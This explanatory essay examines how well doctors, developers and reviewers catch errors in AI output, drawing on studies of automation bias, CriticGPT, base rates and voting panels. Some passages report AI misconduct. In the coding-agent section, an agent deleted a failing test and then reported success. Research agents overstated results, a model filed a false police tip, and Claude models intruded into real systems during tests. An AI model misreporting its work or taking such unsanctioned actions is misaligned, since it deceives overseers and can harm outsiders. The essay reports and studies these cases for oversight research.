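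*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025) reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers judged 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain, with and without AI. Some cases included false alarms, where the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. The table gives the share of mammograms that readers categorised correctly and the share of false-alarm cases rated unremarkable.

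| Readers | Comparison | With wrong AI advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | −59.9 points |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | −56.5 points |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | −36.8 points |
| Aneurysms, inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% | −40.0 points |
| Aneurysms, moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% | −13.3 points |
| Aneurysms, very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0 points |

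When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists categorised 26 percentage points more mammograms correctly than inexperienced ones. However, the very experienced radiologists were still 37 points less accurate with wrong suggestions than with right ones. Experience helped, but not enough for a hospital to assume that a senior radiologist makes the system safe.

The 37-point difference for mammograms overstates the harm from wrong advice, because it compares accuracy under wrong advice with accuracy under correct advice. If the very experienced radiologists would have got 70% right without advice, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 25 points and correct ones raised it by 12. The aneurysm results avoid this problem because they compare readers using AI with the same readers working without it. However, each experience group had only three readers,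 so the lack of change among the most experienced is weak evidence that experience makes people immune to AI errors.

Experience made little difference when the AI was correct or absent. Inexperienced and very experienced readers scored within three points of each other on mammograms with correct suggestions, and without AI they rated the same share of the harmless aneurysm cases as unremarkable. The differences appeared when the advice was wrong, so a hospital that tested its staff only on cases the system got right would learn little about who could catch its mistakes.

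Neither experiment used a language model. Dratsch and colleagues simulated the AI product, and it was wrong on 30% of the last 40 mammograms. Radiologists who saw errors this often in ordinary work might stop trusting the system or learn which kinds of scan it handles badly.

### Wrong advice from language models

Recent experiments have repeated the test with text from language models. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested 20 radiology residents and found that the more advanced residents had 0.09 times the odds of showing automation bias. If the junior residents had accepted half of the wrong estimates, the advanced residents would have accepted about 8%. The exact figure is unreliable because there were so few participants, and the residents read written descriptions of breast scans, not the scans.

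Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. A randomly assigned half received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with errors deliberately inserted in three of the six cases.

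Blinded reviewers gave physicians who saw unaltered recommendations an average diagnostic reasoning score of 84.9%, and those who saw recommendations with planted errors 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% of cases with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

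These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors did not lower accuracy on the other three, the share of correct diagnoses fell by about 29 to 37 points where the advice was wrong, to between 54% and 62%. Physicians who spotted one error may also have stopped trusting good advice in the other cases, so the drop on the cases with errors may be smaller than this estimate. However, NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger than the average.

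The trial shows that flawed advice still had a large effect on physicians who had received 20 hours of instruction and were free to ignore the advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether it helped, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. It also doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none, since both groups had access to ChatGPT.

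A well-timed cue may help more than general instruction. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested 72 physicians with AI training on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a coloured traffic light and a rating for each recommendation, averaged from the judgements of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

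The traffic light flags which case needs checking, so the physician isn't detecting errors unaided. If all three models made the same mistake, the light would be green and would falsely reassure the physician. The trial also can't show whether the traffic light or the benchmark figure caused the gain.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes a model makes by itself. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) left GPT-4's output unaltered in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists, averaging 13.6 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. Some received no AI help, while the others saw a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

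When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis gave the same wrong answer 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying text was also wrong. The rate was 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning and 63% to 80% for those who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities.

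The format may not be the whole explanation, because the groups also faced different errors. GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it produced a list, five when it gave a single diagnosis and four when it reasoned step by step. The seven may have included more errors that were easy to believe. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistakes without any help, so a wrong answer that matched the model's wasn't necessarily caused by it.

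### Whether doctors resisted or just held back

The strongest evidence that specialists can resist wrong advice comes from dermatology. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 laypeople to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 images, and an image classifier diagnosed ten of them correctly. Some participants also received a language model's explanation, which supported the classifier's diagnosis whether it was right or wrong.

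Laypeople who read these explanations gained 13.4 points of accuracy when the AI was right and lost 21.1 when it was wrong. Those who saw only the diagnosis gained 8.6 and lost 14.6. Because the AI was usually right, the explanations still raised average accuracy by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the diagnosis alone. With explanations, the gain and loss would cancel out if the AI were right about 61% of the time. Above that level, a more persuasive system can raise people's average accuracy while making them worse at catching its errors.

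The explanations mostly applied real diagnostic criteria to ambiguous details, and seldom described features that weren't in the picture. One, for example, gave the mismatched halves of a harmless mole as evidence of melanoma. A layperson can see that the mole is lopsided, so the explanation seems right. Checking the diagnosis independently requires knowing how lopsided harmless moles can be.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs in their own words. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), Xu explains that an expert can test an explanation against existing knowledge, while a less experienced person may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

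The physicians' accuracy may have stayed stable because it was already low. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. Someone who would have been wrong anyway can adopt the AI's wrong diagnosis without becoming less accurate, so stable accuracy doesn't show that the physicians rejected the advice, as it would have if they had started at 80%.

The doctors also made limited use of good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of their cases, but with its help their first answer was right only about 33% of the time. Around 60% had the right diagnosis among their three answers, so many seem to have added the AI's suggestion lower on their list. Doctors who are reluctant to put any AI suggestion first will seem to resist its errors, even if they can't tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

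A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task addresses part of the problem. Xu and colleagues labeled people "deferential" if they got cases right only when the AI did. After adjustment for other differences, students were about 7 percentage points more likely than physicians to get this label. But the label partly reflects knowledge. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of failing all of the two or three cases the AI got wrong, and could then be labeled deferential.

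The same problem affects the finding, highlighted in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026), that the most deferential people did worst without AI. People who know less probably do lean on the system more, but they would also misjudge more of the cases the AI gets wrong even if it had no influence on them.

Seeing the AI's answer first made both laypeople and physicians more deferential by this measure. The increase was largest, at 19 points, among physicians who received explanations from the language model. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. But the order made no clear difference to accuracy by the end of each case. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which late suggestions hardly helped doctors who had already formed a hypothesis. Asking doctors to diagnose first keeps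 their initial judgment independent, but it may also make it easier for them to dismiss good advice.

### Experience and the benefit of help

Experience seems to predict who resists wrong advice better than it predicts who gains from AI help overall. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that dermatologists were 79.9% accurate when they saw only the AI's predictions and 82.7% accurate when they also saw explanations. Among the 61 dermatologists who reported their experience, the correlation between experience and improvement was −0.08. With a sample of that size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.2.

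Individual results also varied widely around the average. In the published version of the dermatology study, 34 dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), the benefit that 42 orthopaedic doctors got from a language model did not differ significantly by seniority (p = 0.10). The sample was too small to rule out a difference and included no junior doctors.

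These results need not conflict with the mammogram experiment. Beginners can gain more from right advice and lose more from wrong advice, so the two effects can roughly cancel out in an average. An organisation choosing an overseer should care more about performance on the system's mistakes, and an average over mostly correct advice is a poor measure of that.

### When the system is right more often than the doctor

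An overseer who is usually wrong takes a risk in overruling a system that is usually right. Microsoft published such a case in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, uses what Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes as a simulated panel of clinical experts. MAI-DxO decides what to ask about the patient, orders tests and revises its working diagnosis as results arrive.

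Microsoft's AI diagnostic system found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. These were general physicians working alone on simulated cases, so a cardiologist with a hard heart case, or a team of specialists, might have come closer to the system's score.

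A physician who scored 36% and always replaced the system's diagnosis with their own would reduce accuracy from 83% to 36%. The table shows the expected results for 100 cases if the physician's mistakes were independent of the system's.

| Cases | Only the system is right | Only the physician is right |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 53 | 6 |
| Emergency cases | 42 | 9 |

When the physician and the system disagreed and one of them was right, it would be the system about nine times out of ten on the hard cases and four times out of five on the emergency cases. A physician would need unusually good evidence to justify overruling it. A physician who corrected four of the six hard cases but replaced five right diagnoses with wrong ones would lower accuracy from 83% to 82%.

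Something similar happened to the radiologists tested by Spitzer and colleagues. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly. Radiologists who saw that reasoning departed from its correct diagnoses 6% to 9% of the time, or in about one to one and a half cases each. They also rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses, or nearly three of the four. The model alone still outscored them, so at most about half of their rejections of wrong diagnoses can have led to the right one.

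Doctors can also fail to benefit from a better system without formally overruling it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with others who used conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians' median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. GPT-4 is an older model, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions later work that found stronger benefits when doctors also had AI training or a workflow designed for collaboration.

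### When people and models make different mistakes

A less accurate overseer can still improve the result if people and models fail on different cases. The physicians' 36% accuracy in the Microsoft study isn't enough to determine how many of the system's failures they could have corrected. They could have corrected none if they were right only on cases the system also got right. If they were right on every case it missed, a perfect way of choosing between the two answers would raise accuracy from 83% to 100%. If their mistakes were independent of the system's, the maximum would be about 89%.

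Xu and colleagues offer some evidence that AI and people make different mistakes. The AI tended to do better when signs of disease were subtle, and people did better when symptoms were atypical or the image contained something unexpected. The researchers based this on the images where the AI most outperformed people and those where people most outperformed the AI, but any two imperfect judges will each do better on some images. The pattern is plausible, but the study doesn't measure how often it holds.

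Doctors can use such differences only if they also know when they are likely to be right. In the dermatology study, physicians' confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy without AI (r = 0.08) but a moderate one when they read a language model's explanations (r = 0.49). Better calibration could help them overrule the system only when they have good reason to. Laypeople's calibration got worse when they read explanations of a wrong diagnosis, so the same text might help a doctor decide when to object but leave a patient convinced of a wrong diagnosis.

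Doctors in a hospital may also have information that the system lacks, whereas in a simulation everything relevant is in the case file. A nurse may mention that the patient stopped taking a medicine last week, or the doctor may see that the blood result belongs to somebody else. A doctor can catch that kind of error without being better than the system at diagnosis, as long as they learn the correct fact from another source. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's assessments of real patients with physicians' independent ones. Published results for each case would show how often the physicians were right when the system was wrong.

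## AI developers looking for errors in AI output

A developer reviewing an AI's medical diagnosis would have to rely on knowledge of the model rather than the medical knowledge a doctor would use, and researchers have rarely tested how well that works. The closest evidence comes from studies of how much people with AI knowledge trust AI systems, and from cases where AI researchers and programmers checked AI work in their own fields.

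### What developers know about a model's mistakes

Developers know things about a model that a subject specialist usually doesn't. They know when its training data ends, so they would be wary of its answer about a law passed a month later. They may know that it handles Welsh badly because it saw little Welsh in training. They also know from their tests how often it fails on different kinds of question and which failures recur.

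Knowing which errors a model tends to make helps developers decide where to look. Suppose a model writes a report with 300 factual claims, and earlier tests showed that most of its errors involve dates and references. A developer with an hour to check the report would start with the dates and references, while a specialist in the report's subject might read from the beginning and run out of time.

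Test results are averages. A developer who knows that a model gets 90% of tax questions right should expect about one wrong answer in ten, but doesn't know which one. The failure rate helps the developer set the criterion, but telling the wrong answer from the right ones takes sensitivity (d'), which requires knowing something about tax or where to look it up.

A language model calculates each word from billions of stored numbers. Its developers can record every step of that calculation, but they have no reliable way to tell from the record whether a particular answer is true. The probabilities the model assigns to words are only a rough guide, because they measure how likely the words are to come next, and a popular misconception can be very likely.

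### Trust in explanations

Interpretability tools are meant to show why a model gave a particular result. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, a tool might show that a short employment history lowered the applicant's score the most. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using such tools and surveyed 197. The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

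*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), a smaller study, had a more encouraging result. The researchers interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners who tried a new tool on a practical task. Most used it successfully to answer questions about the model, but some struggled with background ideas such as prior class probabilities (the share of each category before anyone looks at a particular case). The researchers concluded that even experienced practitioners need a good tutorial.

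Technical knowledge can also change what people read into an explanation. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reports early signs that people familiar with the technical side of computing differed from others in how much confidence an explanation gave them and how understandable they found it. In a follow-up, *The Who in XAI* (2024), Ehsan and colleagues compared people with and without an AI background. Both groups trusted numbers too much, but for different reasons. Those without an AI background tended to take numbers as a sign of intelligence, while those with one thought the numbers could help them diagnose the system's behaviour, even when nothing explained what the numbers meant.

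A developer could easily make that second mistake. People who debug models for a living are used to finding meaning in columns of figures, and may find some where there is none. However, these studies measured understanding and trust, not how many wrong answers each group accepted, so they don't show that developers miss more errors than other people.

### Confidence in one's own results

*AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, examined how accurately people judge their own performance when using AI. In the first of two studies, 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population that had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. People with higher AI literacy, particularly technical knowledge, were more confident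 and judged their own performance less accurately.

The result resembles a finding in the study by Högemann and colleagues, where people with experience of AI image tools were less well calibrated. One possible reason is that people who know more about AI feel surer that they have used it well. They may know how to write a good prompt and take a fluent answer as proof that it worked, even though they can't solve the logic problem themselves.

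The finding is a correlation based on self-reported knowledge, which can be a poor guide to what people do. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills and of their ability to monitor their thinking predicted neither how they managed a language model during a science task nor how well they did. A workshop on AI literacy improved how students used the model but hardly changed their self-ratings. High self-rated literacy may therefore go with overconfidence partly because both reflect a generous view of oneself. Practical instruction in checking answers can still help.

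To help people find errors, though, the instruction would have to teach them how to check AI output. The physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on language models still made many more mistakes when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors.

### AI researchers grading research by AI agents

Developers should do best when the output is about AI, because they know both the subject and the technology. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main research questions from two unpublished papers and gave them to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

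One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differs from what a model for tabular data can handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in credit for using the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original papers were not public, so the agents could not look up the answers.

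The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They were impressed by the literature reviews and by the agents' ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments, but objected mainly to the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing. In the study of data tables, the agent tried several signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

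Kirgis and colleagues had also asked twelve collaborators who worked on AI research, evaluation or policy to predict the results, and eleven answered some of the questions. Their answers are a small test of whether people who know AI well can predict how it will fail.

| Possible outcome | Collaborators' forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A weak accept or better | Median probability 30% | Both papers rejected |
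| Smaller findings of interest to the original authors | Median probability 60% | Yes |
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected them | Yes |
| A loop of technical errors the agent could not fix | 9 of 11 expected it | No |
| False reports of an experiment's success | 4 of 11 expected them | None in the final drafts |

The collaborators predicted the agents' poor judgement but were far too pessimistic about their engineering. An overseer with the same expectations might have spent the first day looking for bugs in the code, even though the code was the soundest part of the work. Some of this pessimism probably came from experience with earlier models, since until recently agents got stuck much more often. Knowledge of typical failures, like knowledge of visual artefacts, needs updating with each generation of models.

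The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers they were reviewing, and they had spent months on their own approach to the same question, which may have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, produced most of the same faults, so those faults were not limited to one model.

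Newer systems have not removed the need for such checks. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Which knowledge found the faults

None of the reviewers' main criticisms depended on knowing how Claude Opus 4.8 works. Some required general scientific judgement. A careful biologist could have noticed that a few failed attempts do not prove something impossible, or that the agent had tested its idea on hand-picked examples. Others required close knowledge of the topic. For example, Nguyen recognised that one paper largely repeated the work of two earlier research groups, which a developer from a different area of AI might well have missed.

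The agents had access to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, in similar words. This suggests a reader didn't need months of work on the exact question to notice most of the faults. The human experts were better at identifying which faults were fatal. The AI reviewer listed serious problems beside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments.

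The AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper, but this is too little evidence to conclude that it could replace the experts. Both papers were bad, so a program that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Another AI reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and the agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

The errors in an Epoch AI experiment were easier to establish because the researchers had a number to compare with. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI models tried to invent a new training technique. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that the models had not seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated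 these results.

Suppose the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60. The best AI attempt would then have raised it to 51.5, and its write-up could truthfully report an improvement. A reader who knew a lot about language models but had never seen the human result would have trouble telling how small that improvement was. Epoch's researchers needed expertise in machine learning to build a fair test, but anyone with both results could then compare them using only arithmetic.

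In both studies, the useful knowledge was mostly knowledge of the subject, which happened to be AI. A developer checking a model's summary of a tenancy dispute would have neither Nguyen's familiarity with the earlier work nor Epoch's yardstick.

### Invented references at an AI conference

AI researchers can also miss simple errors in their own field. A language model asked for a reference may invent a paper with plausible authors, title and year. Reviewers for machine-learning conferences know this better than most people, but in January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, reported about 100 invented references in some 50 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, roughly 1% of those it scanned. The conference's organisers responded that a false reference doesn't necessarily invalidate the rest of a paper.

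GPTZero had a commercial reason to publicise the problem, but its claims are easy to check because anyone can search for a title. Reviewers could have spotted the invented references the same way, without technical knowledge or sharp perception, so their failure suggests that they didn't look.

Reviewers have good reasons not to look for invented references. The two human-written papers that Kirgis and colleagues used had 52 and 69 references. A reviewer with five such papers would have about 300 references to check, which would take ten hours at two minutes each. If 1% of papers contain an invented reference, the reviewer would have only about a 5% chance of finding one. Kirgis and colleagues also note that NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line.

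Expert reviewers often disagree, even on a paper's core arguments. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second run. Those experiments mostly covered human work, and whether a paper is good enough is a more subjective question than whether a reference exists. Still, the results are a reason not to treat one AI researcher's approval as proof that a paper is sound.

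### Programmers looking for bugs

Code offers a clearer test because researchers can plant a bug and count how many reviewers find it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into short programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Other contractors then reviewed the code without knowing where the bugs were. So did ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to critique code.

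The human reviewers came from the pool of people who rated ChatGPT's answers for use in its training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the programming language used, and spent about 50 minutes on each task. They could run the code and consult manuals. Both AI systems still found substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did.

This happened although the bugs were designed to be hard for AI to find. The contractors who inserted them tested each one against an AI critic and were supposed to keep only those it missed in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues report that these bugs were also harder for OpenAI's own research team to find. This is one of the few pieces of direct evidence about model developers checking model output, but the paper gives no score for the team.

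McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews to find out what had gone wrong. They thought the most important reason was that people made fewer comments, followed by missing subject knowledge, such as of a particular Python library, and then by bugs that were very hard to spot. They did not list ignorance of how language models work. The reviewers also had plenty of practice with ChatGPT's answers, but this evidently did not make up for not knowing the library.

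Some programmers would surely have done better, as McAleese and colleagues say. They describe the contractors as typical of those OpenAI employed rather than the best available. The programs were also short, so the results don't show how well people or AI systems would find a fault spread over several files.

Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than those working alone. They also reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone, because they deleted some of its mistaken comments. However, they added their own comments less often. Starting from the AI's comments works well when its list is too long, but reviewers busy judging the list may overlook bugs that the AI missed.

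A second result may overstate the benefit of AI help because it compares different sets of answers. CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT answers that one contractor had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. Contractors who read its criticism agreed that 24% of the answers in which it reported a problem deserved a substantially lower rating. Without such help, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to 6% of the "flawless" answers.

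The 24% refers only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, whereas the 6% refers to all answers. If CriticGPT had flagged a quarter of the answers, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of all answers. CriticGPT would then have shown people where to look without increasing the number of bad answers found. Contractors may also have accepted some criticisms because they sounded convincing, as doctors sometimes accept a wrong diagnosis.

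Coding agents have since taken over much larger tasks, and reviewers now often begin with the agent's own summary. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one example, an agent that was supposed to update a set of tests deleted one that kept failing, then reported that it had converted the tests.

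At that rate, a programmer who supervises ten sessions a day would see a severe case about once a week. The other 49 summaries that week would be free of this fault, which gives the programmer little reason to keep checking. To find the deleted test, the programmer has to compare the summary with the changes to the files. Any competent programmer could do that in a few minutes, and knowing how the agent was trained would hardly speed it up.

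### A false tip that took 72 days to find

Sometimes nobody looks at the output. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website that passes information to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form indicating that it might have information about the murder.

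The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the fake tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The site that received the tip had marked it as spam, so it never reached the centre that vets such information. The police found no sign of a breach.

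Anyone who read the form and knew that a program had filled it in would have known that the tip was false, even without understanding language models. Anthropic's staff knew more about Claude than almost anyone else, but that knowledge could not help them judge an action they had not yet noticed. The police also had a copy of the tip in the website's records, but were unaware of it until Anthropic contacted them.

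Finding the tip took 72 days, which depended on whether a person or program was searching the test records for this kind of action. Reporting it took another nine days, which depended on the company's procedures. Better technical knowledge among the staff probably would not have shortened either step.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action the company had found. According to the paper, the known cases had minimal real-world impact. After the discovery, Anthropic shut down the automated test, added a validation step for future tests and temporarily cut off internet access in all its internal tests of Claude.

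An earlier investigation shows how hard it can be to search such records, even for the company that made them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is about tests in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did, and identified three incidents.

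That search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. Its staff had not realised that the transcripts belonged in the search, which was a failure of record-keeping more than of understanding AI.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review. At one minute per transcript, a person would have needed about 90 working years to do that review and about 4,700 to read all 481 million.

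The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Its reliability depends on both automated steps, since people could read only a tiny fraction of the material. Technical expertise matters in designing such a search, because the designers must decide which traces the first scan should look for and test whether Claude recognises misconduct in another Claude model's transcript. A developer can do that work well without being better than other people at spotting errors when reading AI output.

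## Choosing people to oversee AI output

When AI-made or incorrect items are rare, even a skilled judge's warnings are mostly false alarms. Anyone choosing an overseer therefore needs an estimate of the base rate, which is the share of such items in the material the overseer will check.

### What a warning is worth

In the 2019 survey of StyleGAN faces, people with a lot of AI experience had a hit rate of 72.6% and a false alarm rate of 17.8%, compared with 57.1% and 33.6% for the others. Half the faces were AI-made, a far higher share than most picture desks or claims departments see.

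Suppose both groups kept the same rates on 10,000 pictures, of which 100 were AI-made. The experienced judges would catch 73 of the 100 but also flag 1,762 genuine pictures, so their verdict of "AI" would be right about 4% of the time. The others would catch 57 and flag 3,326 genuine pictures, which makes their verdict right about 2% of the time. The general formula, with b for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, is:

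share of "AI" verdicts that are right = bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]

| Share of items that are AI-made | "AI" verdicts right, much AI experience | "AI" verdicts right, little AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 2% |
| 10% | 31% | 16% |
| 50% | 80% | 63% |

If 1% of the pictures were fake, the experienced judges would wrongly flag 24 genuine pictures for every fake they caught, compared with 58 for the other judges. Whether 24 is acceptable depends on how the flags are used. A picture editor can settle each case by phoning the photographer, but a university that punished students based on judgments with this error rate would punish 24 innocent students for each guilty one.

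The experienced judges could reduce false alarms by flagging only the most blatant cases, but they would miss many more fakes. For half of their warnings to be right at the same sensitivity (d' of about 1.5), they would have to be so strict that they caught only about 3% of the fakes. Similarly, an overseer who checks for errors in letters from a system that gets one in 100 wrong will mostly object to correct letters, unless the false alarm rate is very low.

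### Five judges instead of one

A majority vote can do much better than one person. The experienced judges were right 77.4% of the time on average. If five such people voted and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right whenever at least three of them were:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five experienced judges are each right 77.4% of the time and make their judgments independently, their majority vote will be right about 92% of the time. For five less experienced judges, who are each right 61.7% of the time, the figure is only 71%, which is worse than one experienced judge working alone.

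Voting also helps with rare fakes, though less than the 92% suggests. The experienced panel would catch about 87% of fakes and wrongly flag about 4% of real pictures. If 1% of pictures were fake, 17% of its warnings would be right. If the panel flagged a picture only when all five members agreed it was fake, 92% of its warnings would be right, but it would catch just one fake in five.

These figures assume that the judges make their mistakes independently, which is hard to arrange. Five developers who all learned that StyleGAN draws poor backgrounds will probably all suspect a real photograph with a strange background and all accept a fake with a clean one. If five judges followed the same cue on half the pictures and made independent mistakes on the other half, their majority would be right about 85% of the time, because they would give identical answers on the first half and voting would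 not help there. Colleagues from one laboratory or one medical school are likely to share more cues than strangers. Some pictures are also hard for everyone, whatever their training.

Combining the ratings of a real panel can improve accuracy only slightly. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about five ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. If the workers' mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time. The five expert readers of AI-written articles did so well as a group because they seldom made the same mistake, so an organisation should look for people who make few mistakes and don't make the same ones.

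### Developers, specialists and mixed panels

A panel of developers makes most sense for source detection on output from models they know, and for deciding which kinds of answer need checking. Its members would all lack much of the knowledge needed to catch errors about medicine or law, and voting would not supply it.

Specialists can fill that gap, but overseeing an AI may not come naturally to them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which domain experts oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which saved no time and made the task unpleasant. After some reflection, they preferred to check a subset, such as tests with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse.

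Someone who grades a test before looking at the AI's mark has an independent answer to compare with it. An organisation could keep some of that benefit by having specialists do a random tenth of the work from scratch. Checking only extreme marks is riskier because the AI may also make mistakes in the middle of the range, which overseers would miss.

Adding developers to a panel of specialists can make it worse if everyone has an equal vote. For example, a pharmacist might notice 80% of wrong doses and two developers 20% each. If they judge independently and it takes two objections to stop a prescription, the panel will stop about 30% of the wrong doses, far fewer than the pharmacist would alone. Letting any one member stop a prescription raises this to 87%, but if each member wrongly objects to 10% of correct prescriptions, the panel will also hold up 27% of those. It is usually better to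 divide the questions, so that the pharmacist judges the dose and the developers look into why the system got it wrong.

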